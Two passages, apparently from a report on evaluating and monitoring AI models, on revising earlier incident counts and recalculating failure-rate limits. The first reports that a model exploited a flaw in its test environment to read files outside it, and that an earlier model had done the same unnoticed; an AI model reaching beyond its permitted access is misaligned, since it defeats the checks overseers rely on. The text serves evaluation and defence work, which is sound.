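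A later discovery can also show that an earlier count of zero was wrong. A company testing Fable 5.1 for Anthropic found that, in one of thousands of trials, the model had used a flaw in the test environment to read files outside it. The testers then searched their earlier results and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing in the same test without anyone noticing. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Developers should keep their transcripts so that they can run an improved judge over them and correct any published count that was wrong.

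Because failure rates change over time, and attackers may try harder once a model is well known, the company could recalculate the limit every month using only recent traffic. The limit would be less precise, but the company could notice a rise in the failure rate. A published jailbreak that works on similar models is reason enough to repeat the elicitation campaigns before the expiry date.
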